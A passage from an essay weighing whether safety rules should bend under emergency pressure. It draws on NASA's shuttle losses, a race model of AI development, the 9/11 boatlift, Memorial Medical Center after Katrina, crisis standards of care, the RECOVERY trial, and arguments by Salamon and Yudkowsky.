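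The loss of a second shuttle supports Vaughan's view that the fault lay more in the organisation than in particular people. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter, much as it had once treated the burned O-rings. By the time Columbia was lost, the managers responsible for Challenger had moved on or retired, and the agency had rewritten many of its procedures.

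However, disasters are a biased sample, because researchers study the organisations in which drift ended in an accident and rarely those in which somebody stopped it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way, but concedes that its historical cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. NASA's own record is also more mixed than the story of the O-rings suggests. Challenger's last launch had already been delayed three times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a delay of two months. NASA also stopped flying when it found a cracked fuel duct, which was obviously dangerous. It put the schedule ahead of safety mainly when the danger was ambiguous.

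The case has a more serious limit as evidence of what fear does to safety rules, because the managers did not believe that a disaster was near. According to the commission, neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall thought the erosion was critical, and one headquarters official recalled that the boosters had been among the least of the programme's worries. Boisjoly had used the word "catastrophe" in a warning memo in 1985, but it had lost its force because it was also the official label for what would happen if any of more than 700 shuttle parts failed.

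Drift therefore requires only a deadline and a run of good luck, not a belief that catastrophe is imminent. Boisjoly, who was the most afraid, was also the most insistent on caution. If fear generally has this effect, people who expect their own work to cause a disaster should be harder to hurry than NASA's managers were. The argument that fear erodes safety rules must have a different basis.

### What a threat does to a group

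Urgency may wear safety rules away because threat changes how people think and make decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in a similar way. They take in less information, from fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. Both changes push them towards whatever response they have learned best. In this theory, as Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise it, a threat is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

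The first two changes harm a safety culture. A junior engineer with an awkward test result has fewer people to tell, and fewer people have the authority to act on it. Thiokol's half-hour in private looks like an example, because four managers took over a decision that the engineers had thought was theirs. But the threat they faced was an unhappy customer and a slipping schedule, and such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight.

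The push towards well-learned responses could preserve safety rules or weaken them, depending on what the organisation has practised. A reactor crew that has practised an emergency shutdown a hundred times will probably shut the reactor down, but a company whose main habit is shipping products will probably ship. The theory therefore predicts that threatened organisations will become more rigid, not that they will drop their rules, and a rigid organisation might keep to its checklist. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research and added no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

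At Mann Gulch, a valley in Montana, people did know that they might be about to die. On 5 August 1949 a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near what they expected to be a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can control by ten the next morning (Weick, 1993, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*). The fire crossed the gulch and came up the slope at them faster than they could climb. The foreman, Wag Dodge, told the men to drop their tools. He then lit the grass in front of him, lay down in the burned patch and called on the others to join him, but none did. Thirteen men died, and Dodge and two others survived.

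Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, argues that the men's understanding of the situation and their structure as a crew collapsed together. They could no longer tell what was happening, so the foreman's orders made no sense to them. Once they stopped acting as a crew with a leader, each man had only his own judgement to go on. No emergent norm formed either, and although Dodge's idea would probably have saved his men, they had no time to work out why he was lighting a fire in front of the one they were fleeing.

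Weick based his analysis of the Mann Gulch fire on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* and did not investigate the fire himself. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post about Weick's influence on organisation studies, questions whether his empirical analysis is reliable enough to support the theories and advice others have built on it. Even if he is right, the confusion at Mann Gulch lasted minutes, and nobody there skipped a safety check to save time. People who expect a catastrophe in five years have time to explain their ideas to each other, and they may use it to work out reasons for hurrying.

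### The lesser-evil argument

People who break a safety rule usually want to be able to explain why. Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, studied how members of one organisation talked about breaches of its safety rules, and found that they explained the breaches by appealing to intentions. Someone who meant well could break a rule and still count as a responsible colleague. Having to meet a schedule is a fairly weak excuse. Believing that a catastrophe is near can provide a much stronger one, because the person who cuts a safety check can say she is doing it for safety.

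She argues that somebody is going to build this dangerous thing, and that if we slow down, someone worse will build it first, so the most responsible course is to hurry, even if that weakens our own precautions.

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that a company and a less careful rival are both developing the same dangerous technology, and that whoever finishes first determines whether there is a catastrophe. Let w be the company's chance of being first, p the risk of catastrophe if it is, and q the risk if the rival is. Then

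Total risk = w·p + (1 − w)·q

The figures below are an illustration, and none of them is an estimate of any real danger.

| Situation | w | p | q | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its safety checks | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The company cuts checks and gains speed | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| The rival cuts checks too and catches up | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| The company restores its checks alone | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

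The total risk starts at 22 per cent. By cutting its checks, the company makes its own product 50 per cent more dangerous, but it also becomes more likely to beat a rival whose product is more dangerous still. The total risk falls to 21 per cent, so the cut looks justified, and someone who cares only about preventing the catastrophe would make it.

The rival then notices and cuts its own checks to catch up. The company's chance of being first drops back to 40 per cent, and the total risk rises to 27 per cent. The company has given up some of its safety and gained nothing. The plan would fail even if the company kept its lead. With a 60 per cent chance of being first and the rival's risk up to 35 per cent, the total risk would be 23 per cent, which is still worse than at the start.

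Restoring the checks is hard too. Suppose the company would lose the same 20 points of probability that it gained by cutting them. If it restores them and its rival does not, the total rises to 30 per cent. At each step, a company that takes its rival's behaviour as fixed can show that cutting checks, or leaving them cut, reduces the danger. The two-team prisoner's dilemma had the same structure, except that those teams were selfish. Here the company wants only to prevent a catastrophe, but it can still end up making one more likely.

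Both companies can also make this argument. Suppose they are equally careful, each with a risk of 10 per cent, but each believes the other's risk is 30 per cent. If both cut their checks and each company's risk rises to 15 per cent, the total risk also rises from 10 to 15 per cent, whoever wins. The staff of both companies would still sincerely believe that they had made the world safer.

### The race model

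Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing.

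In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake it with a level just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would then be nearly 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, if it lost, so it will cut its safety and overtake. The leader can deter this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4, where the follower would get about 0.2 whether it overtook or not. The leader then wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

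Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows its rival is close behind knows that being careful could let the rival overtake it.

The teams in the model choose full safety when there is no enmity between them, because neither minds if the other wins. Each can also trust the other to be careful when neither would gain from haste. The lesser-evil argument removes that trust. A company that expects its rival to be reckless has as much reason to dread losing as one that hates its rival. Distrust can therefore lead people to race even if they bear each other no ill will and care only about avoiding a catastrophe.

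### When the argument is sound

The lesser-evil argument still holds if the rival is much more dangerous, is close to finishing and cannot go any faster. In that case, the second row of the table is correct and hurrying reduces the risk. The neighbour who drives through a red light with an injured passenger is in a similar position, because the injury does not worsen faster when she speeds up. Some of the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb thought they were in this position too.

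A company would need a good estimate of how dangerous its rival is to know that it is in this position. In the example, cutting the checks lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk is above 25 per cent. If the true figure is 20 per cent, the same cut raises the total from 16 to 17 per cent. Companies know little about their competitors' safety work, and their staff are obviously tempted to assume it is poor.

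They would also need to know how the cut would change their own risk, and the shuttle's history suggests that this is hard to estimate. Thiokol's engineers had the burned rings to examine and still underestimated the maximum erosion by more than half. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The lesser-evil argument can depend on whether a risk is 15 or 18 per cent, and the checks a company proposes to cut may be its best means of finding out.

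The speed gained has to be real and lasting, which depends on how the rival responds. The rival may not respond if it doesn't know about the cut or is already going as fast as it can. Otherwise the company should expect to end up in the third row.

For hurrying to reduce the risk, coming first must also prevent the rival's catastrophe, but the formula leaves out what the loser does next. If the rival finishes its own version a year later with the same 30 per cent risk, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 37 per cent with the company's checks and about 40 per cent without them. In that case hurrying only adds to the danger, unless the winner can use its lead to stop the rival or make the rival's version safer.

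Finally, the company has to compare cutting its checks with its other options. If an agreement or a regulator could lower the rival's risk from 30 to 20 per cent, the total risk would fall to 16 per cent with the company's own checks intact, a far larger reduction than the one percentage point it gained by hurrying. People who think they are in a race may stop looking for such options, particularly if a threat narrows their attention as Staw and colleagues describe.

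Even a sound decision to cut a check can start the kind of drift Vaughan found at NASA. Suppose the rival never reacts and the first cut lowers the total risk from 22 to 21 per cent. A second cut of the same size, which raises the company's own risk to 20 per cent and its chance of being first to 80 per cent, would bring the total back to 22 per cent. Someone who redid the sum before each cut would accept the first and refuse the second. But by then the first cut has done no visible harm, the new level of checking feels normal, and a colleague who wants to stop has to prove that one more cut would be dangerous.

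## Whether rules should give way in an emergency: two answers

Hardly anyone thinks every safety rule should hold in every emergency, though the danger of drift is a good reason to distrust exceptions. Many disaster planners believe some rules should be relaxed, as long as everyone has agreed beforehand how far and who decides. Others, including some research ethicists and some of the people most worried about AI, believe an emergency is a reason to keep standards, because mistakes then do more harm and people's judgment is worse.

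### Breaking rules after 11 September

When the World Trade Center fell on 11 September 2001, people who had run south were stranded at the tip of Manhattan, because the trains had stopped and the bridges and tunnels were shut. Nobody had planned an evacuation by boat, but ferries, tugs, tour boats and fishing boats came to fetch them, at first without being asked. According to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016), they took half a million people off the island within nine hours.

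The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf reached New York two days after the September 11 attacks and stayed for two months. Their paper *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* describes several rules that people relaxed or got round. The most important was the limit on how many people a passenger vessel may carry, which is set in each vessel's certificate. The Coast Guard allowed its inspectors on the waterfront to let boats exceed the limit if they judged it safe.

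The inspectors could make two mistakes, letting a boat be overloaded or leaving behind people who could have got away. A certificate guards only against overloading. That is enough on an ordinary day, because a commuter who misses one ferry can take the next. On 11 September the second mistake mattered too, and an experienced inspector who could see the boat and the crowd could weigh the two risks better by using judgment than by following the certificate.

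Regulations required truck drivers to cover the debris they carried away, but some of it was hot enough to set the tarpaulins on fire. Environmental officers consulted the health department and then issued fewer citations for uncovered trucks.

A third case is more doubtful. To control access to damaged buildings, the city gave each contractor a limited number of badges without names on them. One supervisor had about 20 badges but needed more than 20 workers. He sent 20 in, had one come back out with all the badges, used them to bring in another 19, and repeated the process. Kendra and Wachtendorf count this as creative too, and it got buildings inspected and repaired sooner. But the Coast Guard and the environmental officers were relaxing rules that they enforced themselves and whose purpose they understood, while the supervisor was evading somebody else's rule. The people guarding the site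 could then no longer tell from the badges how many workers were inside an unstable building.

Kendra and Wachtendorf admit that the main difficulty with improvisation is that it happens outside any framework of control, so one group's solution can create problems for another. They also saw officials quarrel over how quickly the emergency required them to act. Trucks leaving the site needed washing down because the dust was a health hazard. Both departments involved were trying to protect people, but the health department wanted equipment at once, while the construction department wanted time to design a heated structure that would still work in December.

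Their early assessment of Hurricane Katrina, written for the Social Science Research Council and based largely on press reports, blames inflexibility for much of what went wrong. Drivers with truckloads of ice reached their destinations and rang head office for instructions instead of unloading. The federal emergency agency waited for specific requests from local officials, who could not make them because they did not know what they needed. The Coast Guard, whose commanders could act on their own judgement in the field, rescued an estimated 22,000 people.

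Kendra and Wachtendorf think that people improvise well when they have planned together, because they know one another's abilities and agree on what they are trying to achieve. New York's emergency managers had practised together so often that they could rebuild their lost operations centre on a pier, where they had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September 2001. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* notes that improvisation nevertheless has a poor reputation, since it seems to show that somebody failed to plan. Some plans do more harm than good. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that supposedly cover every contingency but mainly reassure the people who commissioned them.

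### Memorial Medical Center

After Hurricane Katrina, doctors and nurses at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to improvise in far worse conditions. Sheri Fink (2009), a journalist and doctor, reconstructed the events from interviews with dozens of people and previously unavailable records. The hospital's 246-page emergency plan had no guidance on a complete power failure or on evacuating through flooded streets. Maintenance staff had warned the year before that fairly shallow water could disable most of the building.

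On Tuesday 30 August 2005, with the water rising, the doctors met and agreed that newborn babies, pregnant women and critically ill adults in intensive care should leave first. The head of the medical department then proposed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should go last. Such an order means only that staff should not revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped, and a patient can have one for years without being close to death. But he believed that these patients had the least to lose, and the others agreed. They expected rescuers to empty the hospital within hours, so nobody thought the decision momentous. None of the doctors Fink interviewed could remember discussing the 52 patients on the seventh floor, which a separate company, LifeCare, rented for people who needed long, intensive treatment.

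The new rule was an emergent norm, and it lasted long after the expectation behind it proved false. Early on Wednesday the backup generators failed. Staff sorted the more than 100 remaining patients into three groups and taped a number to each patient. Those they judged very ill, and those with do-not-resuscitate orders, got a 3 and would leave last. Most of those waiting no longer received intravenous fluids or oxygen. The staff had little or no training in triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for all, and followed no established system. One woman begged to cancel her mother's do-not-resuscitate order and says the LifeCare staff told her that no doctor was available to do it.

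Boats and helicopters finally arrived in numbers on Thursday morning. Fink found that at least 17 patients were injected with morphine, the sedative midazolam or both after the final evacuation began. Some were extremely ill and might not have survived the journey, but several were almost certainly not close to death, according to staff who had treated them and a specialist who reviewed their records.

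Two doctors who gave the injections described their intentions differently. John Thiele told Fink that the goal was to let the patients die. Anna Pou, a cancer surgeon, has said that she gave drugs to relieve pain and anxiety, not to kill anyone.

The cases of two heavy patients show how much depended on a patient's category and on who knew about him. Emmett Everett weighed 380 pounds and could not walk, but he was alert, had fed himself breakfast and had asked his nurse not to let them leave him behind. A group of staff on the seventh floor concluded that he was too heavy to move, and he died that day. Several people running the evacuation told Fink that nobody had told them he was there, and that they would certainly have found a way to get him out. Rodney Scott, who weighed more than 300 pounds and could not walk either, was last in line because he might block the route. Four men pushed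 him into a helicopter at about nine that evening, and he was still alive four years later.

The staff were exhausted and frightened. State police had told them everyone had to be out by five o'clock. Thiele expected armed people to storm the building once it was empty, partly because of exaggerated rumours spreading through the city. Some colleagues objected. Bryant King, a younger doctor new to the hospital, said hastening death was not a doctor's job, and he left when he saw Pou with syringes. He told Fink he did not think his opinion would have made a difference, since nobody had listened when he protested against turning neighbours away.

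In July 2006, state agents arrested Pou and two nurses on suspicion of murder. The coroner asked outside experts about nine deaths on the seventh floor. Four classified at least eight of the nine as homicides, while another said nobody could determine the cause of death in bodies that had lain in the heat for ten days. The grand jury heard from the coroner but from none of his forensic experts, and prosecutors were openly unenthusiastic about the case. In July 2007, the grand jury declined to indict Pou on any of ten counts. The district attorney had already decided not to prosecute the nurses. Pou later settled civil claims with families and helped write three Louisiana laws that protect health workers from most civil suits over their work in disasters, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

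So no court has decided what happened at Memorial, and Pou declined to discuss that Thursday in detail with Fink. But the history of the triage rule can be described without knowing anyone's intentions. A few doctors made it in a hurry for an evacuation lasting a few hours. It put people last because of a form that meant something else, and nobody had the job of reconsidering it when the helicopters came. Supporters of agreed emergency procedures conclude that the staff needed better rules, but one could equally conclude that they needed to keep the existing rule against doctors killing their patients.

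### Crisis standards of care

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the US government asked the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, how hospitals should work when a disaster leaves them without enough staff or equipment. The institute's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) sets out a procedure for establishing these standards, which are rules agreed in advance for how medical care may change when a disaster makes normal care impossible.

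The guidance distinguishes three conditions. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual space, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it adapts these or finds substitutes, but patients should still get treatment that works about as well. In crisis care, it can no longer treat patients about as well as usual, so some face a higher risk of death. According to the California nursing-home association CAHF (2025), crisis care begins when staff start to allocate resources for the good of the community instead of the individual patient.

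A hospital may not act for long on its own judgement that it has reached this point. The Institute of Medicine assigns the formal declaration to the state government. The declaration activates legal protection for staff and should apply across the affected area, so that a patient's chances do not depend on which hospital the ambulance goes to.

The guidance separates indicators from triggers. An indicator is a measurement that warns of trouble, such as a falling number of free intensive-care beds. A trigger is a change in staff, space or supplies that puts patients at greater risk. The committee found no evidence that any particular indicator predicts when a hospital will need crisis standards, so it offered its examples as expert opinion. It insisted that hospitals should try to anticipate and prevent shortages rather than wait for a trigger.

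Before formal triage begins, a hospital must have identified what is running out and used all its spare capacity. It must have conserved, reused and substituted supplies as far as possible. It must have asked local and regional officials for help. It must also have established that supplies from elsewhere will not be enough, and that it cannot move its patients or bring in equipment in time. A state of emergency must be in force or about to be declared.

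The decisions then go to a triage team of at least two experienced clinicians. A patient's own doctor should not be on it, because the patient still needs someone to argue for him. The team writes its reasons in the patient's record, and a hospital committee reviews its decisions every day. If the patient's condition changes, his doctor can ask the team to reconsider. Patients get scarce ventilators for a trial period, and staff reassess every patient at least once every 24 hours.

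In the committee's view, a disaster does not change medical ethics. Doctors still owe every patient the best care they can reasonably give, and patients who cannot have a ventilator must still get pain relief. The rules have to treat people consistently whatever their race, disability or ability to pay. The committee recommended against using age as a criterion unless the public had agreed to it, and cautioned against relying on do-not-resuscitate orders, as the doctors at Memorial had done. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) adds that a disaster never justifies careless decisions or wilful misconduct.

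The procedure is also meant to be temporary. The Institute of Medicine tells hospitals to return to conventional care as quickly as possible, by bringing in supplies or moving patients out. CAHF advises facilities to define indicators and triggers for returning to conventional care as well as for departing from it. At Memorial, such a rule would have required someone to reassess every patient assigned a 3 as soon as the helicopters landed.

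### How the procedure fared in the pandemic

Covid-19 reached American hospitals eleven years after the first guidance, and many states were still not ready. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, found 31 state plans and compared them with the Institute's recommendations. Only 18 had a strong ethical grounding, and 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility. In about half of the plans, then, a doctor could not easily have learned when the rules would change or who would change them.

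Chrisco, Williams and colleagues (2022) report in *540 Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* that several states put crisis standards into force. Elsewhere, doctors often rationed care without any declaration. *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, an interview study, describes doctors who went to great lengths to give everyone some care and avoid refusing anyone outright. Some patients therefore got treatment that was late or much worse than usual. Staff had to decide on their own at the bedside what was still acceptable, and many doubted themselves afterwards.

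*Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, a later set of interviews, covers December 2020 to December 2021. A clinician in Minnesota said that almost nobody had been in an official crisis, "but we've been in crisis". One in Idaho reported that all the intensive-care doctors thought the state should probably declare a crisis, while administrators at their hospitals did not feel they were in one. The interviews show that people using the same plan could disagree about whether its conditions had been met, although they cannot show how common such disputes were.

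Bedside decisions also led to the opposite mistake. According to *Experts Revisit Processes Surrounding Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), some clinicians rationed care unnecessarily, and put patients at risk, because they had not passed the problem up the chain of command. A doctor on a full ward may not know that a nearby hospital has a bed.

People also objected to the content of the rules. *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2* records that states revised their triage protocols through the spring and summer of 2020, after complaints that the protocols discriminated by age and disability. Experts still disagree about which scheme is best. *Simulating crisis triage*, a study from May 2026, notes that the schemes differ substantially, and that most rank patients by a severity score from a single day and ignore whether they are getting better or worse.

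The pandemic thus exposed a weakness in this approach, which depends on somebody declaring the crisis. A declaration is unpleasant to sign because it means telling the public that some patients will not get the care they need. When officials hesitate, the old rule officially stays in force while bedside staff abandon it one by one, without a triage team or daily review.

A more serious objection is that a procedure for making exceptions can erode the rule, because agreeing in advance on how to set a rule aside can make people more willing to do it. NASA used such a procedure to issue waivers for the shuttle's damaged seals.

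Defenders of crisis standards can reply that their procedure is much stricter than NASA's. The hospital cannot prolong the crisis on its own, it has to try the alternatives first, and each decision is open to review the next day. At NASA, the booster manager could grant his own project an exception. Defenders can also argue that doctors will ration care during a shortage with or without a procedure, and that having one lets them do it openly instead of each deciding alone.

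I find this reply convincing for hospitals, where an outsider can count the ventilators.

The case for letting rules give way is weaker when the emergency is a matter of opinion. A company that wants to skip a safety review because a rival may be ahead has no comparable shortage to point to, and usually no outside authority to ask.

### Keeping standards in a pandemic

Medical researchers faced a different version of the question in 2020, when thousands of people were dying of Covid-19, which had no proven treatment, and many doctors felt they could not wait for slow, careful trials. The philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism* (2020) that a crisis does not excuse lower scientific standards.

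They rejected the idea that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. A weak study can mislead doctors into giving a useless or harmful drug to a great many people. It also uses up patients, staff and attention that a better study needs and that are scarce in a pandemic. They also rejected the idea that randomisation, deciding by chance who gets a treatment, conflicts with a doctor's duty to the patient. If experts do not know whether a drug helps or harms, a patient loses nothing by having chance decide.

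London and Kimmelman set out five conditions that a trial should meet even in an emergency. It should address an important gap in knowledge with a promising treatment. Its design should be rigorous enough to detect an effect that matters to patients, so that a negative result is also useful. The researchers should plan their analysis in advance and stick to the plan. They should report the results completely and promptly. The trial must also have a realistic chance of recruiting enough patients while the answer can still help.

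Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration found in *Trends in COVID-19 Therapeutic Clinical Trials* (2021) that only about 5 per cent of the treatment groups in Covid-19 trials worldwide were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows what the others could have achieved together. A team at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient in March 2020 and had more than 11,000 by mid-June, from hospitals across the country. Of the 2,104 patients given dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, 22.9 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,321 who received only the usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 per cent. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors had been giving widely, did not reduce deaths; 27.0 per cent of patients died with the drug and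 25.0 per cent without it.

A small trial could not have found the overall benefit of dexamethasone except by luck. The difference in deaths was 2.8 percentage points. For two groups of size n₁ and n₂ with death rates p₁ and p₂, the typical error due to chance (the standard error) is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 100 patients in each group, this comes to about 6 percentage points, more than twice the effect. A trial of that size could easily have made the drug look dangerous. With RECOVERY's numbers, it is about 1.1 points, small enough for the effect to be detected. A hundred small trials that differ in their doses, patients and outcomes do not simply add up to one large trial, even if they enrol as many people.

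Standards take time to meet, and people can die in the meantime. On 11 September, an inspector who insisted on every boat's certificate would have left people on the waterfront. But RECOVERY was both fast and rigorous. The team enrolled its first patient nine days after drafting the protocol and announced the dexamethasone result within a hundred days. It moved this quickly by using short forms and collecting little data on each patient, so that busy hospital staff could take part. The team gave up much of ordinary research practice but kept randomisation and a large number of patients, without which the trial would have been pointless.

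This brings the two answers closer together than they first appear. The Coast Guard also dropped a number but kept the purpose behind it, which was to get passengers across the water alive. London and Kimmelman oppose dropping the part of a rule that achieves its purpose. That part can be hard to identify, and people in a hurry are likely to underestimate the parts whose benefits they cannot see. RECOVERY also had the support of a national health service. A doctor in a single hospital could not have organised such a trial, and London and Kimmelman would advise her to join a larger one instead of starting her own.

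### How long it lasts and how well people know what to do

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon offers a way to tell which emergencies justify departing from normal life. She co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and wrote the essay for people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they feared AI.

Her first test is how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals and exercise or by running up debts, but they will be worse off later. Staying up may be right for someone who has to solve a problem in the next five hours, but someone who has a year to solve it will do better to sleep.

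The second test is how well people know what would help. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what she needs, and it may make sense for her to work exhausting hours at a dull job. Someone who does not know what would solve her problem should hold on to her general abilities even when time is short, because she cannot tell which she will need.

Salamon thinks AI fails both tests as a reason for emergency behaviour. She would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and she believes nobody has an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. The second point matters more to her. She therefore wants people who work on the problem to build abilities that will be useful in many situations, including honesty, trust in one another's word and the integrity to tell the truth when afraid.

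Her essay is about sleep, hobbies and friendships, and she calls some of its opinions hard to justify. But the tests also suit safety rules, since an organisation that skips its reviews also gains time now by risking problems later. The boat evacuation passes both tests, because it lasted nine hours and everyone could see that the people on the shore needed to get to the other side. Pandemic research fails both, because the pandemic was going to last for many months and nobody knew which drugs worked. Memorial is a mixed case. The emergency lasted only days, but the staff did not know which patients would survive or when help would come, and the decisions that now look worst depended on guesses about those two things.

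A critic could say that the first test gives bad advice to people who really have little time. If a catastrophe is two years away, habits that take ten years to show their benefits are hard to justify. Salamon answers with the second test, because people can know they are short of time without knowing how to use it. People who want to hurry usually think they have a good plan, though, and this answer is unconvincing if one of them does.

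One reader of the essay wrote that it made him notice how attractive emergencies are, because every move seems forced and nobody has to take responsibility for difficult trade-offs. He also pointed out that calling something an emergency is an effective way to get people's attention and effort, so people will do it more often than the facts warrant.

### Distrusting one's own reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), arguing that people should keep certain ethical rules even when they are convinced that breaking them would do more good. He is a writer and researcher who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he takes the danger seriously.

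Yudkowsky argues that in the small groups in which humans evolved, people who gained power tended to leave more descendants, and they were more likely to gain it if they sincerely believed they were acting for everyone's good. We have therefore inherited minds that produce honest but mistaken reasons for seizing power or doing away with rivals. He calls this running on corrupted hardware. Someone who knows this about himself should recognise that the thought "breaking this rule would be for the best" may come from this bias. He will do more good by following a rule against such acts than by judging each case on its merits, because the rule guards against his own faulty judgement.

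The reasoning is about probability, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that breaking a serious rule is justified in 1 case out of 100. In 90 per cent of the cases where it is justified, a person recognises this. In 10 per cent of the cases where it is not, they become convinced that it is. Out of 10,000 cases, they will be rightly convinced in 90 and wrongly convinced in 990. Although their judgement is fairly good, their conviction is correct only about 8 per cent of the time.

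An emergency changes these numbers in two ways. Fear and tiredness make false convictions more common, say 30 per cent instead of 10, which would cut the share of correct ones to about 3 per cent. But real emergencies also contain more cases in which a breach is justified. If the proportion rises from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100, a conviction is correct 25 per cent of the time, even with the higher error rate. Whether to act on it then depends on how bad each mistake would be. A one-in-four chance of being right is far too low to justify killing a patient, but it might be enough to justify letting a few extra passengers onto a ferry.

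Thiele's account of Memorial fits the pattern Yudkowsky describes. He told Fink he knew the injections were technically a crime but that they seemed right to him, and he still thought so years later. His reasons included the beliefs that nobody was coming for these patients and that armed intruders would get to them first. By nine that evening, rescuers had taken every other living patient out of the hospital.

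The best objection to Yudkowsky is that following the rules can also be self-serving. The officials who waited for the correct form while people sat on rooftops in New Orleans were protecting themselves from blame, and may well have sincerely believed that following procedure was best. If people should distrust their reasons for breaking rules, they should arguably also distrust their reasons for insisting on them.

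Yudkowsky can answer that the two mistakes are not equally dangerous. His examples are murder and cheating to gain power, where a mistaken breach does great and irreversible harm, and a rule against murder rarely stops anyone from sending a boat. This is a good defence of a few absolute prohibitions. For the hundreds of lesser rules in a safety manual, his argument supports only the more modest conclusion that the person who wants an exception should not be the one who grants it. The Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion when it kept the bedside doctor off the triage team, though its worry was that the patient would lose an advocate. Yudkowsky's argument also counts heavily against the lesser-evil case for cutting safety checks, since a company that concludes it must win a race for everyone's sake has reached the kind of conclusion he thinks people should trust least.

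### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about whether rules should bend in an emergency also disagree about how people behave, and evidence can settle some of that second disagreement. If a threat by itself makes groups enforce their norms more strictly, there is less reason to fear that members will abandon those norms in an emergency, although a group may also enforce a bad norm more strictly. If people stop cooperating once they expect everything to end, those who believe a catastrophe is coming may be the least safe people to trust with exceptions. It also matters whether people who control the danger, such as reactor crews, behave differently from people who are only exposed to it, such as flood victims. Yudkowsky and Salamon both write as though people who understand how fear distorts their judgement can partly protect themselves against it. If they cannot, an organisation needs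 outside checks. Every scheme in which an organisation writes its own rules in calm times depends on the organisation still obeying them under pressure, when it has the power to rewrite them.

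## Does a greater threat make norms stronger? Experiments and surveys

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues argue that societies that face more threats develop stronger norms. Their tightness-looseness theory calls a society tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weaker and it tolerates more violations. When wars, epidemics or natural disasters are frequent, people need to act together to survive, and strict rules make that easier. Safer societies can allow more freedom, which leaves more room for new ideas.

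If the theory also holds for organisations, a company whose staff fear a catastrophe should become stricter about its rules, including its safety rules. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, give two reasons why a threat might tighten even norms unrelated to it. Frightened people may fall back on norms in general as a safe guide to behaviour. Enforcing minor rules may also get a group's members into the habit of obeying the important ones.

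Most of the evidence for the theory comes from comparing countries, which differ in many ways besides the threats they have faced. Recent work has also cast doubt on the usual measure of tightness, which asks people how strong their country's norms are. Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues (2025), in *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness*, found that the supposed causes of tightness do not predict the answers, which probably reflect people's stereotypes about their own nation. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* (2026), a study of 25,000 people in 83 societies, found that such impressions were almost unrelated to how strict the norms were, with a correlation of 0.10. Only strictness was linked to historical threats. The stricter societies also had higher death rates from Covid-19, so their norms did not obviously help them with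 a new danger.

### A month of shared danger

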